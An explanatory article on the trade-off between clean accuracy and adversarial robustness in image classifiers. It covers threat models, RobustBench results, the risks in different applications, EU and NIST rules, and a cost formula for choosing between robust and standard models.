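# Choosing between accuracy and adversarial robustness for a deployment, and serving robust and standard models together

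## What clean accuracy and robust accuracy measure, and why they conflict

Adversarial robustness is a machine-learning model's ability to keep giving the right answer when someone deliberately alters its input to make it fail. Most classifiers lack it. A standard model, trained only for accuracy on ordinary inputs, can classify photographs almost perfectly and still get every one wrong after changes that most people would barely notice. Researchers can train robust models that withstand many such changes, but these models usually make more mistakes on ordinary inputs. Anyone deploying a classifier that people might attack therefore has to decide how much accuracy on ordinary inputs to give up for robustness, and whether to use one model or a robust and a standard model together.

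### Adversarial examples and threat models

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered slightly to make a model misclassify it. Suppose the input is a photograph of a horse from CIFAR-10, a long-used research dataset of 60,000 tiny colour images in ten classes. The image is 32 by 32 pixels, and each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value between 0 and 255. The attacker moves each of these 3,072 values up or down by at most 8. To a person, the result usually still looks like a horse, perhaps a slightly grainy one. But the attacker has chosen the direction of every change so that the small effects add up inside the model, and a standard model now assigns the image to another class.

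A threat model specifies what the attacker knows, wants and may change. In the horse example, the attacker knows the whole model, wants any wrong answer and may change each colour value by up to 8. The largest permitted change is the attack radius, ε, which researchers usually write as a fraction of the full colour range, here 8/255. A cap on each value is an ℓ∞ ("L-infinity") limit. An ℓ2 limit caps the overall size of the change instead, so the attacker can alter a few pixels a lot or many pixels a little. Most research uses one of these two limits, mainly because they are convenient. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) notes that the right set of permitted changes depends on the application, and that other researchers have studied rotations, shifts and smooth distortions.

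Robustness under one threat model may not carry over to another kind of disturbance. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, in *RobustBench*, a public benchmark of robust models, give an example with heavy artificial fog on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. A standard model got 74.4% of them right, and three models with ℓ∞ robustness got between 22.0% and 38.8%. (Averaged over many kinds of corruption, they add, robust training does help.)

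Clean accuracy is the share of unmanipulated inputs that a system gets right. Robust accuracy is the share it still gets right when an attacker alters each input within stated limits. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) presents a model that classifies 9,368 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images correctly, a clean accuracy of 93.68%. Under attack, it still classifies 7,371 of the 10,000 correctly, a robust accuracy of 73.71%. The 632 images it misclassifies without an attack count as errors in both figures.

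A robust accuracy figure means little without the perturbation radius at which it was measured. *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) reports that one mid-sized network has 92.08% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images and robust accuracy of 80.44% at a radius of 2/255, 66.69% at 4/255 and 43.45% at 8/255.

### Tested and certified robustness

Nobody can try every permitted change to an image, so evaluators normally measure robust accuracy by running particular attacks and counting the images the model still classifies correctly. An attack may fail because the model is robust or because the attack is weak, so the measured figure is an upper limit that a better attack can lower. Certified robustness is a mathematical guarantee that no change within the attack radius alters the answer. The share of inputs that a system both classifies correctly and can certify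 is therefore a lower limit on its robust accuracy. The guarantee holds only for the radius and type of change covered by the proof.

AutoAttack, the usual test, runs four attacks to reduce the risk of relying on a weak one. Three follow the model's gradients, which show how a small change to each pixel would raise the error. The fourth, Square, makes random changes and needs only the model's outputs. An image counts as correct only if the model classifies it correctly under all four attacks. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) shows the value of combining them. It tested a face-recognition model with a privacy defence at a radius of 0.031, close to 8/255. Square alone left 88.8% of the answers correct, and the four attacks together left none.

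RobustBench ranks models by AutoAttack results. Croce and colleagues generally accept only defences that have usable gradients, involve no randomness and run no optimisation at inference time, because other defences often hinder the attack without making the model more robust. They also publish lower scores when someone finds a better attack, including adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence. For example, MeanSparse, a method that adds an operation to an already robust model, scored 75.28% on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, but RobustBench ranks it second because a stronger attack reduced its accuracy to 73.10%.

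| Test set and ℓ∞ radius | Rank | Model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 1 | WideResNet-94-16 by Bartoldson and colleagues | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 2 | MeanSparse on the same network | 93.60% | 73.10% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 6 | MixedNUTS | 95.19% | 69.71% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | – | Standard WideResNet-28-10 | 94.78% | 0.00% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 1 | MIMIR with a Swin-L network | 78.62% | 59.68% |
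| ImageNet, 4/255 | 4 | MixedNUTS | 81.48% | 58.50% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | – | Standard ResNet-50 | 76.52% | 0.00% |

The table shows the 2026 standings. ImageNet, a far larger collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, is the harder test. MixedNUTS blends a standard and a robust model, which explains why it has more clean accuracy and slightly less robustness than its neighbours. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reported in July that the newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024, so the table may miss later progress that nobody has submitted.

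### How adversarial training works

Most robust models come from adversarial training, in which the developer attacks the model throughout training and teaches it the right answers to the attacked inputs. Tsipras and colleagues write the goal as a minimisation over a maximisation:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(x+\delta,\,y;\,\theta)\Big]$$

Here x is an image, y its correct label, δ the attacker's change and θ the model's weights. L is the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. The inner part searches for the most damaging change within the radius, and the outer part searches for weights that keep the average damage low.

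In practice the two parts alternate. For each batch of images, the training program starts from a random change within the radius and computes the gradient of the loss with respect to every pixel value. It moves each value a small fixed step in the direction that raises the loss, then clips any change larger than ε back to that limit. Bartoldson and colleagues repeated this update ten times per image, with a step size of 2/255 and a radius of 8/255. The program then holds the attacked images fixed and adjusts the weights to lower the loss on them, as in ordinary training. It attacks the next batch using the updated weights. A training iteration therefore takes about nine times as much computation as a normal one. Variants such as TRADES put an explicit weight on clean performance in the loss.

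### The price in clean accuracy

To measure fairly how much clean accuracy a robust model loses, we need to compare it with a standard model that somebody would deploy. The standard models in the RobustBench table are small by current measures, so the table can make the loss seem small. The leading robust model on CIFAR-10 is 1.1 points less accurate on clean images than the standard model listed there, but it also had 300 million synthetic training images. The ImageNet leader is two points more accurate than the standard model listed for that dataset.

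Bunzel set out to find a standard model's accuracy to compare with each of 186 robust models on the leaderboard. Where a figure was available for a standard model with exactly the same architecture, the robust models were less accurate by an average of 7.9 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 14.0 on CIFAR-100 (the same kind of images in 100 classes) and 8.5 on ImageNet. For CIFAR-10 models designed to resist the weaker ℓ2 attack, the average gap was 4.0 points. The standard models' accuracies came from published papers and model collections, and the models weren't retested under the same conditions, so the decimals aren't very reliable.

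These averages include some old and weak models. The ten most robust ImageNet models have a higher mean clean accuracy, 77.9%, but that is still 13 points below the best standard model on record and 4.6 points below the median one. The relevant gap depends on which model the builder would otherwise have used. Bunzel gives the example that a 2-point loss may be acceptable in exchange for protection against attacks, while a 10-point loss may make a model unusable in production.

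### Why the two accuracies conflict

Tsipras and colleagues built a small mathematical model in which the conflict is provable. The task is to guess a label y, which is either +1 or −1. One strong feature equals the label 95% of the time and its opposite otherwise. There are also d weak features, each a random number with variance 1 and mean ηy, where η is tiny. A single weak feature is barely correlated with the label, but averaging many of them cancels the noise. With 10,000 weak features and η = 0.03, their average is centered three standard deviations on the correct side of zero, so a classifier that uses only the weak features is right more than 99% of the time, compared with 95% for the strong feature alone.

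Suppose an attacker can shift every feature by up to 2η, which is 0.06. This hardly changes the strong feature, which is +1 or −1. But it can move the mean of each weak feature from ηy to −ηy, so their average is centered three standard deviations on the wrong side of zero. Accuracy drops from above 99% to below 1%.

A classifier that combines the strong and weak features can resist the attack only by giving up clean accuracy. Consider 100 clean inputs, of which five have a strong feature that points to the wrong class. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy makes one mistake in the 100, so it must follow the weak features over the strong one in at least four of those five. In the other 95 inputs the strong feature is right, but the attack makes the weak features point the other way. The classifier still follows the weak features at the same rate, so it gets at most 19 right. In general, if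 the strong feature is right with probability q and the classifier's clean error is e, robust accuracy cannot exceed e × q/(1 − q). With q still at 95%, a classifier with 96% clean accuracy has at most 76% robust accuracy. A classifier that ignores the weak features gets 95% on both measures.

More data does not help in this setting, because the conflict lies in the distribution itself. Tsipras and colleagues found a matching pattern in experiments on real images. Adversarial training could raise clean accuracy when there were few training examples, most clearly on handwritten digits, but the benefit faded and then became a loss as the training set grew. Ilyas and colleagues extended the idea to image classifiers generally. According to the summary of their account in *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026), models learn features that help clean classification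 but are sensitive to small perturbations, and robust training removes those features.

The proof's weak point as an argument about photographs is its assumption that no classifier is both highly accurate and robust. This is true of the toy task, but real tasks may well have such a classifier, and people seem to be an example. Tsipras and colleagues concede this possibility, but answer that people score below machines on some benchmarks, perhaps because the machines use brittle features that people ignore. They add that even if an ideal classifier exists, current models may depend on such features and lose accuracy without them. The theorem shows that the conflict can be unavoidable, but it doesn't establish how much of the measured gap is unavoidable.

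### Whether better training or definitions could remove it

Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Alignment*, attribute much of the gap to the way adversarial training treats borderline images, those whose predicted class an attack can change using less than a tenth of the full perturbation radius. On CIFAR-10, they weakened the training attack on these images alone. Robust accuracy hardly changed, while clean accuracy did change, and improved at a suitable attack strength. Weakening the attack on all the other images seriously reduced robustness. Conventional adversarial training therefore seems to lose some clean accuracy without gaining robustness in return.

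The method based on this finding improves both measures modestly. With a ResNet-18 network, it raised clean accuracy from 82.92% under plain adversarial training to 83.69%, and accuracy under AutoAttack from 46.74% to 47.94%. A standard ResNet-18 reaches 93.02% clean accuracy in Bunzel's reference table, so a gap of more than nine points remains. This is decent evidence that training methods lose some accuracy unnecessarily, but it doesn't yet show that they account for most of the loss.

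Other researchers suspect that the conflict comes from how robustness is defined. Pang and colleagues argued in 2022 that a proper definition could reconcile the two goals, but their best CIFAR-10 entry on RobustBench did not close the gap either, with 89.01% clean accuracy and 63.35% robust accuracy. A more concrete problem with the definition emerged with the 2024 record. Bartoldson and colleagues reached 73.71% under AutoAttack, about three points above the previous best, and fitted curves to hundreds of training runs to predict the effect of more computing power. The curves flattened near 90%, and reaching that level would take roughly 10^30 arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of the time.

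To find out why the curves stop short of 100%, the researchers showed the 2,629 attacked images that had defeated their model to three people and to GPT-4, then a leading AI model. These testers often misclassified the images too, and by the study's criteria 727 of them no longer showed a recognisable example of their original class. For example, people disagreed that one image of a horse still showed a horse after the attack. In 39% of the 727, most of the human testers made the same wrong choice as the model. Excluding these invalid images raises the record model's robust accuracy to 79.49%. The exact count is uncertain because all three people belonged to the research team, but it is hard to dispute that a radius of 8/255 on such tiny images sometimes lets an attacker change what the picture shows. When that happens, a model that still gives the original label is not obviously right. Invalid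 images therefore explain part of the gap to 100% robust accuracy, but not the loss of clean accuracy, which is measured on unaltered images.

### The conflict in fine-tuned models

Most builders today fine-tune a large pre-trained model, i.e. continue its training on their own data, instead of training one from scratch. The conflict appears in fine-tuning too. *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues, 2025) tested 231 fine-tuned image models across seven fine-tuning methods and tracked robustness during training. Robustness first rose together with accuracy, then peaked and declined. On Caltech256, a set of photographs in 256 classes, several methods reached about 90% clean accuracy within 1,000 training steps. Robust accuracy peaked at about 25% near step 400 and ended at about 10%.

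None of these models had adversarial training, and the attack radius was only 1/255, so the figures don't show how a fine-tuned robust model would rank on RobustBench. They are consistent with the explanation from weak features, in which the model first adapts its existing features, then learns fragile details of the new data to gain its last points of accuracy. The loss of robustness in that last stage varied with the task. On CIFAR-10, whose classes the pre-training data already covered, robustness stayed fairly steady over the last two points of accuracy. On a set of 200 bird species, where the model has to learn fine distinctions, robustness fell sharply over the last ten points.

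## Who could attack, what errors cost and what the law requires

Giving up several points of clean accuracy makes sense only if somebody is likely to attack the system and the attacks would do more harm than the extra mistakes on ordinary inputs. Both conditions depend more on the application than on the model, so a builder can work out much of the answer before training anything.

### Questions to answer before choosing a model

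The builder should first ask who would gain from a wrong answer. A spammer gains every time a filter lets a message through, but it is much harder to think of someone who would profit from spoiling a company's internal sales forecast.

Attackers also differ in how much access they have to the model. A white-box attacker knows everything about it, including its defences. A black-box attacker can only submit inputs and see the outputs, and a grey-box attacker falls in between. Most of the attacks behind RobustBench scores need white-box access, so a model may be more robust than its score indicates in a deployment where attackers know less.

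Even an attacker with a motive and good access may have an easier method than adversarial examples. Someone who wants to get malware past a virus scanner can craft an adversarial example, but a "packer", a cheap tool that disguises a file's contents, may work without any machine learning. A robust model is of little use while the easier method still works.

Errors of the same kind can also have very different costs. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2025) gives the example of a model that approves a loan by mistake. An ordinary borrower may repay the loan, or the courts may compel repayment. An attacker may already have moved the money to a country that won't cooperate, so the loss can be many times larger.

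The builder also needs to know whether a person or another sensor checks the model's outputs, and which ones. Many systems refer only uncertain cases to a person, which works badly under attack. Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt (2026), in *Robustness Meets Uncertainty*, tested adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models that could decline to answer. With a tolerated error rate of 5%, models trained with three strong existing methods could answer only 18% to 26% of attacked images, because they made many mistakes with high confidence. A reviewer who sees only uncertain cases will miss such mistakes, whereas a second sensor that checks every output doesn't depend on the model's confidence.

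People with a security background should help to answer these questions. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey in which people with education or work experience in security were more concerned about attacks, but a background in machine learning made no clear difference. The survey had only 12 respondents, so this is weak evidence.

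### The argument that most companies do not need robust models

Raff and colleagues argue that most companies should concentrate on accuracy and ordinary security. A robust model costs more to train and makes more ordinary errors, a trade-off that they put into a break-even formula. The rest of their argument concerns how likely attacks are. They rate three types of attack at three levels of attacker knowledge, for an average company:

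| Type of attack | Black-box | Grey-box | White-box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning: tampering with the training data | Unrealistic | Unrealistic | Impractical |
| Inversion: extracting the training data or copying the model | Solvable | Solvable | Impractical |
| Evasion: altering an input to get a wrong answer | Realistic | Realistic | Impractical |

Only the evasion row concerns adversarial examples. An attack is "impractical" if obtaining the necessary information would cost the attacker too much, and "unrealistic" if it is unlikely to happen unless the company is negligent. "Solvable" attacks happen, but established tools deal with them. For example, differential privacy adds randomness to a model's answers so that they reveal little about any one person's data.

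The white-box column is based on the idea that someone who knows everything about a company's systems probably has easier ways to harm it. For grey-box evasion, Raff and colleagues cite tests under realistic conditions in which at most 33% of attacks succeeded, compared with 100% with white-box access. The ratings are the three authors' judgement.

They would rather make attacks rarer by changing the system around the model. A service can require a credit card or a cryptographic key before it answers, which raises the attacker's risk and effort. Hand-written rules can restrict when the model makes a prediction. Retraining every quarter can stop attacks built against the old version from working, and random audits limit how common attacks can be. The company can protect against poisoning by attaching a digital signature to each training example and its label, which exposes later tampering.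 It can protect against theft by keeping its original data offline and working with a watermarked copy. These measures add work for staff and inconvenience users, but they don't lower the model's clean accuracy.

Raff and colleagues then apply this advice to eight documented incidents and demonstrations, mostly from MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. They judge that ordinary measures would have been enough in most of them. In one demonstration, researchers copied a translation service for a single pair of languages. Commercial services support over 100 languages, so a thief would have to repeat the attack more than 5,000 times and could reasonably build a rival service instead. Robust models seem most effective to them when an attacker has already stolen data in a security breach, or when the company ships the model to users, who can take it apart. Both situations can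 give the attacker white-box access.

Raff and colleagues' argument is strong on motive but weaker elsewhere. They write that robust training can easily take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation, but the common ten-step recipe takes about ten times as much. Their eight cases come from public records, and an attacker who succeeds unnoticed has no reason to publish. Their grid also fits their conclusions poorly. It rates black-box and grey-box evasion as realistic, which by their own definition makes a robust model an important defence, yet they recommend other measures in such cases because they expect those measures to work. A free public service that has to answer anonymous users immediately can't use most of those measures, so it has more reason to consider a robust model.

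### The case for preparing early

Raff and colleagues advise companies to put robustness on their long-term roadmaps, because they expect adversarial attacks to become the easiest option left for attackers as ordinary security improves. They want some organisations to start now, including banks and others where a successful attack would pay very well, governments and their suppliers, and companies whose models other companies build on. These organisations should list the plausible attacks on each of their models, then make the most exposed models more robust.

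Starting early matters because preparation is slow. In an earlier study that Raff and colleagues cite, only 6 of 28 companies were ready to assign staff to building robust models. Raff and colleagues' estimates of an attacker's effort may also be out of date, since their argument goes back to a 2023 preprint of the same title and AI systems can now do much of an attacker's programming.

The best evidence on how many systems outsiders could attack comes from *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2024). They surveyed 271 people who work on AI in industry between April and July 2023. Only 4.1% reported that outsiders had access to both the model and its inputs, which a white-box evasion attack requires. The share who reported that outsiders had access to the inputs, with or without access to the model, was 34.6%.

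Many of those systems limit the number of queries, or inputs, that a user can submit. Grosse and colleagues compared these limits with 11 papers on black-box attacks. The attacks in eight of the papers needed between 100 and 1,000 queries, and those in only two needed fewer than 100. About 29% of respondents said their system allowed 100 queries or more, including about 16% with no limit. A strict limit would therefore stop many published attacks with very few drawbacks.

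It would not stop a transfer attack, in which the attacker designs the altered input on a similar model and then submits it to the real one. Of the respondents, 48.1% fine-tuned models from a third party. An attacker who can obtain the same starting model can more easily guess how the finished one behaves.

The survey measures opportunities to attack, so it doesn't show how often attacks happen. It may also understate those opportunities, because the figures exclude access by employees and clients, and respondents could report only the access they knew about. About a quarter of respondents left at least one of the main access questions unanswered. Still, the results support Raff and colleagues on white-box attacks and suggest that exposure to black-box evasion is common. Grosse and colleagues found no relationship between respondents' knowledge of AI security and the access their systems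 allowed, which suggests that few companies had set their limits with attacks in mind. It makes sense for most builders to restrict access and queries first, then consider a robust model for any system that outsiders can still query freely and profit from fooling.

### Why a safety-critical system may not need adversarial robustness

When a system's errors can injure people but nobody is attacking it, a standard model is usually the better choice because it makes fewer errors. On ImageNet, Bunzel found an average gap of 8.5 points in clean accuracy between standard and robust models. At that rate, a robust model makes 85,000 more mistakes per million ordinary inputs, and without attacks its robustness prevents no errors to offset them. Tekeste, Al-Hussaeni and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, treat adversarial robustness as a property of a model and safety as a property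 of the whole system, which can be safe even if its model remains vulnerable to some attacks.

A robust model could still be worth having if it also handled natural corruption, such as noise, blur or bad weather, better than a standard model. This benefit should not be assumed, because robust models did far worse than a standard one in the RobustBench fog test. Older studies disagree. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) reports that an adversarially trained model averaged 80.9% on corrupted CIFAR-10 images but 72.7% in fog. Adversarial training gave better results on blurred images than training on images with random noise, but the simpler noise method did better overall. *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (2020) found that adversarial training against ℓ∞ attacks could strongly reduce accuracy on corrupted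 images, especially those with fog or changed contrast.

In contrast, *On the effectiveness of adversarial training against common corruptions* (2021) found that adversarial training helped with most corruptions, with mixed results for fog and contrast. It used a small ℓ2 radius tuned for corrupted images. This may explain much of the disagreement, since a builder who expects attackers would normally train at a larger radius.

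Newer results show that a training method that makes a model more robust to attack can leave it less robust to corrupted images. Sournac and colleagues compared seven adversarial training methods on CIFAR-10. With one common way of varying the training images, one method was 55.9% accurate under attack and 78.2% accurate on corrupted images, while another was 51.2% accurate under attack and 81.4% accurate on corrupted images. Results for other changes in the data are similarly mixed. *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (2026) describes a trade-off in which adversarial training makes a model worse at handling data that differ from its training set, although adversarial changes help in some circumstances. Adversarial training does seem to help with such data in bird-sound recognition, according to *Adversarial Training Improves Generalization Under Distribution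 Shifts in Bird Sound Classification* (2025).

A builder who is worried about blur can train on blurred images. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers* (2026) did this with a widely used image model. (The "adversarial" images in its title are blurred or noisy ones, with no attacker involved.) The model improved on new images with the same kind of corruption, and its accuracy on clean images hardly changed. Training on blur did not help with noise, and training on noise did not help with blur, so the builder has to cover each kind of corruption the system is likely to meet. This still takes less compute than adversarial training and addresses the problem more directly.

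### Five applications compared

The table gives a starting point for five common applications. The details of a particular deployment can change the answer.

| Application | Who would gain | Attacker's access | Easier route | Starting point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malware or spam filter | Criminals, constantly | A copy of the product, or repeated test messages | Packing, for malware | Robust methods if users can take the product apart; several layers of checks otherwise |
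| Face authentication | Thieves and fraudsters | The camera, often with many attempts | Stolen photos and deepfakes | A second form of identification |
| Road-vehicle perception | Few people, mainly saboteurs | The road scene, and the software in a purchased car | Removing or covering a sign | Training on bad weather, plus a second sensor |
| Medical imaging | Disputed | Hospital systems, or the attacker's own scans | Changing the record or swapping the scan | Clean accuracy, unless the sender profits from the result |
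| Internal forecasting | Hardly anyone | Usually none | Rarely relevant | Standard model |

Malware detection is the clearest case for robustness. The antivirus company Cylance used a list of approved features to avoid false alarms. Outsiders worked out the list from the product and added strings from it to malicious files, which the detector then accepted. Raff and colleagues consider robust methods one of the few workable remedies, because anyone can buy antivirus software and study it at home. A robust model has to withstand the changes that malware authors actually make. These attackers added text to a file, so limiting the size of each change, as image research does, would mean little here.

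A spam filter that runs on a company's own servers is less exposed, but outsiders can still learn from its behaviour. The security company Proofpoint included data about its filter's decisions in emails. Outsiders used these data to build a copy of the filter, then found messages that fooled both the copy and the original. Raff and colleagues rate the risk as low because other parts of the detection system still worked.

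Attackers have an obvious motive to fool face authentication, and the losses can be large. Fraudsters in China used stolen photos and deepfakes to pass a government tax office's face check, and obtained $77 million with false invoices. Raff and colleagues recommend registration in person and a cryptographic key, or at least a harder biometric test such as a fingerprint. A model trained against tiny pixel changes would probably not have helped, because a convincing deepfake shows the face that the system is meant to accept. Raff and colleagues also describe a printed sticker that prevents face recognition when worn on a hat. It worked much less well on other recognition models, and a guard who saw the sticker would have reason to suspect the wearer.

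Road vehicles are harder to judge, and none of the eight cases involves one. Anyone can buy a car and study its software, which partly meets the second of Raff and colleagues' conditions. But few people would profit from fooling it, and a saboteur can remove a stop sign without any computation. The cameras also have to process enormous numbers of ordinary images, many of them in fog, where adversarial training has a poor record. Still, one successful attack could kill someone, so the maker can't ignore the threat. Radar gives a second reading for detecting obstacles. A pattern designed to fool the camera is unlikely to change that reading, and radar also helps when the camera fails.

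Researchers disagree about what motive an attacker might have to alter medical images. Finlayson and colleagues warned in 2019 that an attacker could alter a scan so that a model mistakes cancer for a harmless growth, or the reverse. Raff and colleagues reply that getting into the hospital's systems and altering the image unnoticed would take much more effort than changing the patient's record. They add that criminals who attack hospitals mostly use ransomware, which locks files until the victim pays.

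This reply is convincing for an outside intruder, but less so if the sender of the scan profits from the answer, as a clinic does when an insurer pays it more for certain diagnoses. The clinic already controls the image, so it doesn't need to break in. But it might find it easier to send another patient's scan than to alter one, and a robust model wouldn't catch that. Clean accuracy should probably come first for a diagnostic aid inside a hospital, while anyone choosing a model for an insurer's screening tool should look more closely at who sends the images.

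For the internal forecasting tool, a robust model would usually just add errors. Raff and colleagues say the same of models that have no contact with customers. The builder only needs to check that outsiders can't influence the inputs, for example through public data that the tool collects automatically.

### What the rules require

None of the main rules sets a minimum robust accuracy or an attack radius. The European Union's AI Act has the most direct requirement. The European Commission's text of *Article 15* requires high-risk systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and to perform consistently throughout their life. The provider must declare the system's accuracy in the instructions for use, so customers may see a large drop in clean accuracy.

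The article deals with faults and attacks in separate paragraphs. It suggests backup systems and other redundancy for faults, and requires measures against adversarial examples "where appropriate". Grosse and colleagues consider this qualification crucial because outsiders' access varies widely between systems. The Commission must also encourage the development of benchmarks and ways to measure accuracy and robustness, which could eventually lead to numerical standards.

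Providers now have until 2 December 2027 to prepare for the AI Act's high-risk duties for stand-alone systems in listed areas such as employment and critical infrastructure, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). The amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), gives the late preparation of technical standards as one reason for the changes.

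Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk* explains that the high-risk requirements will apply to AI-enabled medical devices from August 2028, alongside the EU's existing device law. Many diagnostic tools will therefore have to comply with Article 15. The Act affects road vehicles only indirectly. A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) notes that Articles 102 to 109, which include changes to the law on vehicle approval, require the Commission to take the high-risk requirements into account. Separately, UN Regulation No. 155 on vehicle cybersecurity requires manufacturers to assess and manage the risks to each type of vehicle, but it also sets no figure for robust accuracy.

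Article 15 may not apply to some systems in the table. The Act lists biometrics as a high-risk area but exempts systems that only confirm a person's claimed identity, as an ordinary face login does. The amended definition of a safety component also excludes AI whose only purpose is to improve performance or efficiency, so the high-risk rules often won't cover an internal forecasting tool unless the Act lists its use as high-risk.

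The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes its guidance as voluntary. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) sets out NIST's taxonomy of attacks. For predictive models, it covers evasion, poisoning and privacy attacks, and it pairs each type with countermeasures and their limits, according to the OECD's summary. In slides about this work, Vassilev writes that an organisation can't maximise accuracy and adversarial robustness at the same time, and has to set its priorities according to the system and its use.

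## Calculating the balance to aim for

After judging the threat and how harmful errors would be, a builder can calculate how many points of clean accuracy to give up for each point of robust accuracy. The formula is simple. The main difficulty is estimating the attack share, p, which is the fraction of the deployed model's inputs that are attacks, because few builders know it and attackers can change it.

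### Expected cost and the exchange rate

Suppose a mistake on an ordinary input costs c_o and a mistake on an attacked input costs c_a. A model with clean accuracy A and robust accuracy R then has an expected cost per input of

$$C = (1-p)\,c_o\,(1-A) \;+\; p\,c_a\,(1-R)$$

The first part is the cost of ordinary mistakes and the second is the cost of successful attacks. Replacing a standard model with a robust one makes the first part larger and the second smaller. The robust model has the lower total when

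$$k=\frac{p\,c_a}{(1-p)\,c_o} \;>\; \frac{A_{\text{standard}}-A_{\text{robust}}}{R_{\text{robust}}-R_{\text{standard}}}$$

The left side, k, is the number of points of clean accuracy worth giving up for one point of robust accuracy, and it depends only on the application. The right side is the number of points of clean accuracy lost for each point of robust accuracy gained, which depends only on the two models.

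*Improving the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off of Classifiers via Adaptive Smoothing* (Bai, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) reports results for two ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10. The standard model has 95.28% clean accuracy and 0% accuracy under AutoAttack, and the robust model has 83.53% and 40.75%. The robust model loses 11.75 clean points and gains 40.75 robust points, so the threshold for k is 11.75 ÷ 40.75, or about 0.29. If both kinds of error are equally harmful, k is p/(1 − p), where p is the share of inputs that are attacks, and it reaches 0.29 only when p is about 22%.

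If 1% of a million inputs are attacks, the standard model makes about 47,000 ordinary mistakes and gets all 10,000 attacked inputs wrong, a total of 57,000 errors. The robust model gets only about 6,000 attacked inputs wrong but makes 163,000 ordinary mistakes, so it makes about three times as many errors overall. The robust model is still better if an error on an attacked input does 100 times as much harm as an ordinary mistake. The standard model's errors then do as much harm as 1,047,000 ordinary mistakes, and the robust model's as much as 756,000. At that ratio, the robust model does less harm whenever attacks exceed about 0.29% of inputs.

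Samsinger, Merkle and colleagues (2021) reached the same rule for equal costs in *When Should You Defend Your Classifier?* They advise against a robust model if the share of inputs that the attacker can alter is at most L / (L + G), where L is the clean accuracy lost and G is the robust accuracy gained. The break-even share was about 17% for an influential early robust model on CIFAR-10, which had a clean accuracy of 87.3%, compared with 95.2% for its standard counterpart.

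The choice of standard model can change the answer as much as the choice of robust model. The table applies the formula to the ResNet-18 pair and to the RobustBench leaders on two datasets, using Bunzel's figures for the best and median standard models. The calculations set the standard models' robust accuracy to zero.

| Robust model | Standard model it would replace | Clean points lost | Threshold for k | Break-even attack share, equal costs |
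|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18, 95.28% | 11.75 | 0.29 | 22% |
| CIFAR-10 leader | WideResNet-28-10, 94.78% | 1.10 | 0.015 | 1.5% |
| CIFAR-10 leader | Best on record, 99.50% | 5.82 | 0.079 | 7.3% |
| ImageNet leader | Median, 82.60% | 3.98 | 0.067 | 6.3% |
| ImageNet leader | Best on record, 91.00% | 12.38 | 0.21 | 17% |

A builder who compares the CIFAR-10 leader with the small standard model on the leaderboard would adopt the leader at a fifth of the attack share they would require if they compared it with the best standard model.

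Bunzel refuses to combine clean and robust accuracy into one score, arguing that any such score hides information. That is a good reason for a benchmark to publish both figures. But a builder has to deploy something, and every choice between two models implies a limit on k, whether or not anyone has calculated it.

### Choosing among several models

With more than two models to choose from, the builder can order them from least to most robust and move along the list as long as each point of robust accuracy gained loses less than k points of clean accuracy. Each such step prevents more harm from attacks than it adds through ordinary mistakes. Once a step loses more than k points of clean accuracy per point of robust accuracy, it increases the total harm. If that ratio keeps rising along the list, every later step also increases the harm.

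Ye, Zhou and colleagues (2026) provide a good set of models for this exercise in *ExGrad*. They trained the same mid-sized network on CIFAR-10 in several ways, including TRADES with three values of β, the weight on robustness. Their own method, ExGrad, tests how candidate training updates would affect attacked images before combining the updates.

| Training method | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
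|---|---|---|
| TRADES, β = 3 | 84.94% | 47.51% |
| TRADES, β = 6 | 84.21% | 49.53% |
| TRADES, β = 9 | 82.40% | 49.88% |
| Plain adversarial training | 83.00% | 49.12% |
| ExGrad, mildest setting | 83.75% | 51.25% |

Raising β from 3 to 6 lowers clean accuracy by 0.73 points and raises robust accuracy by 2.02 points, a loss of 0.36 clean points per robust point gained. Raising β from 6 to 9 lowers clean accuracy by 1.81 points and raises robust accuracy by only 0.35 points, a loss of about 5.2 clean points per robust point gained. If these three were the only models, a builder with a k of 1 should therefore choose β = 6. Plain adversarial training is never the right choice, because β = 6 gives higher clean and robust accuracy.

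Adding ExGrad to the list also rules out β = 6, even though no other model in the table beats it on both measures. Moving from β = 3 to ExGrad loses 0.32 clean points per robust point gained, while moving from β = 3 to β = 6 loses 0.36. When k is below 0.32, β = 3 has a lower expected cost than β = 6, and when k is above 0.32, ExGrad does.

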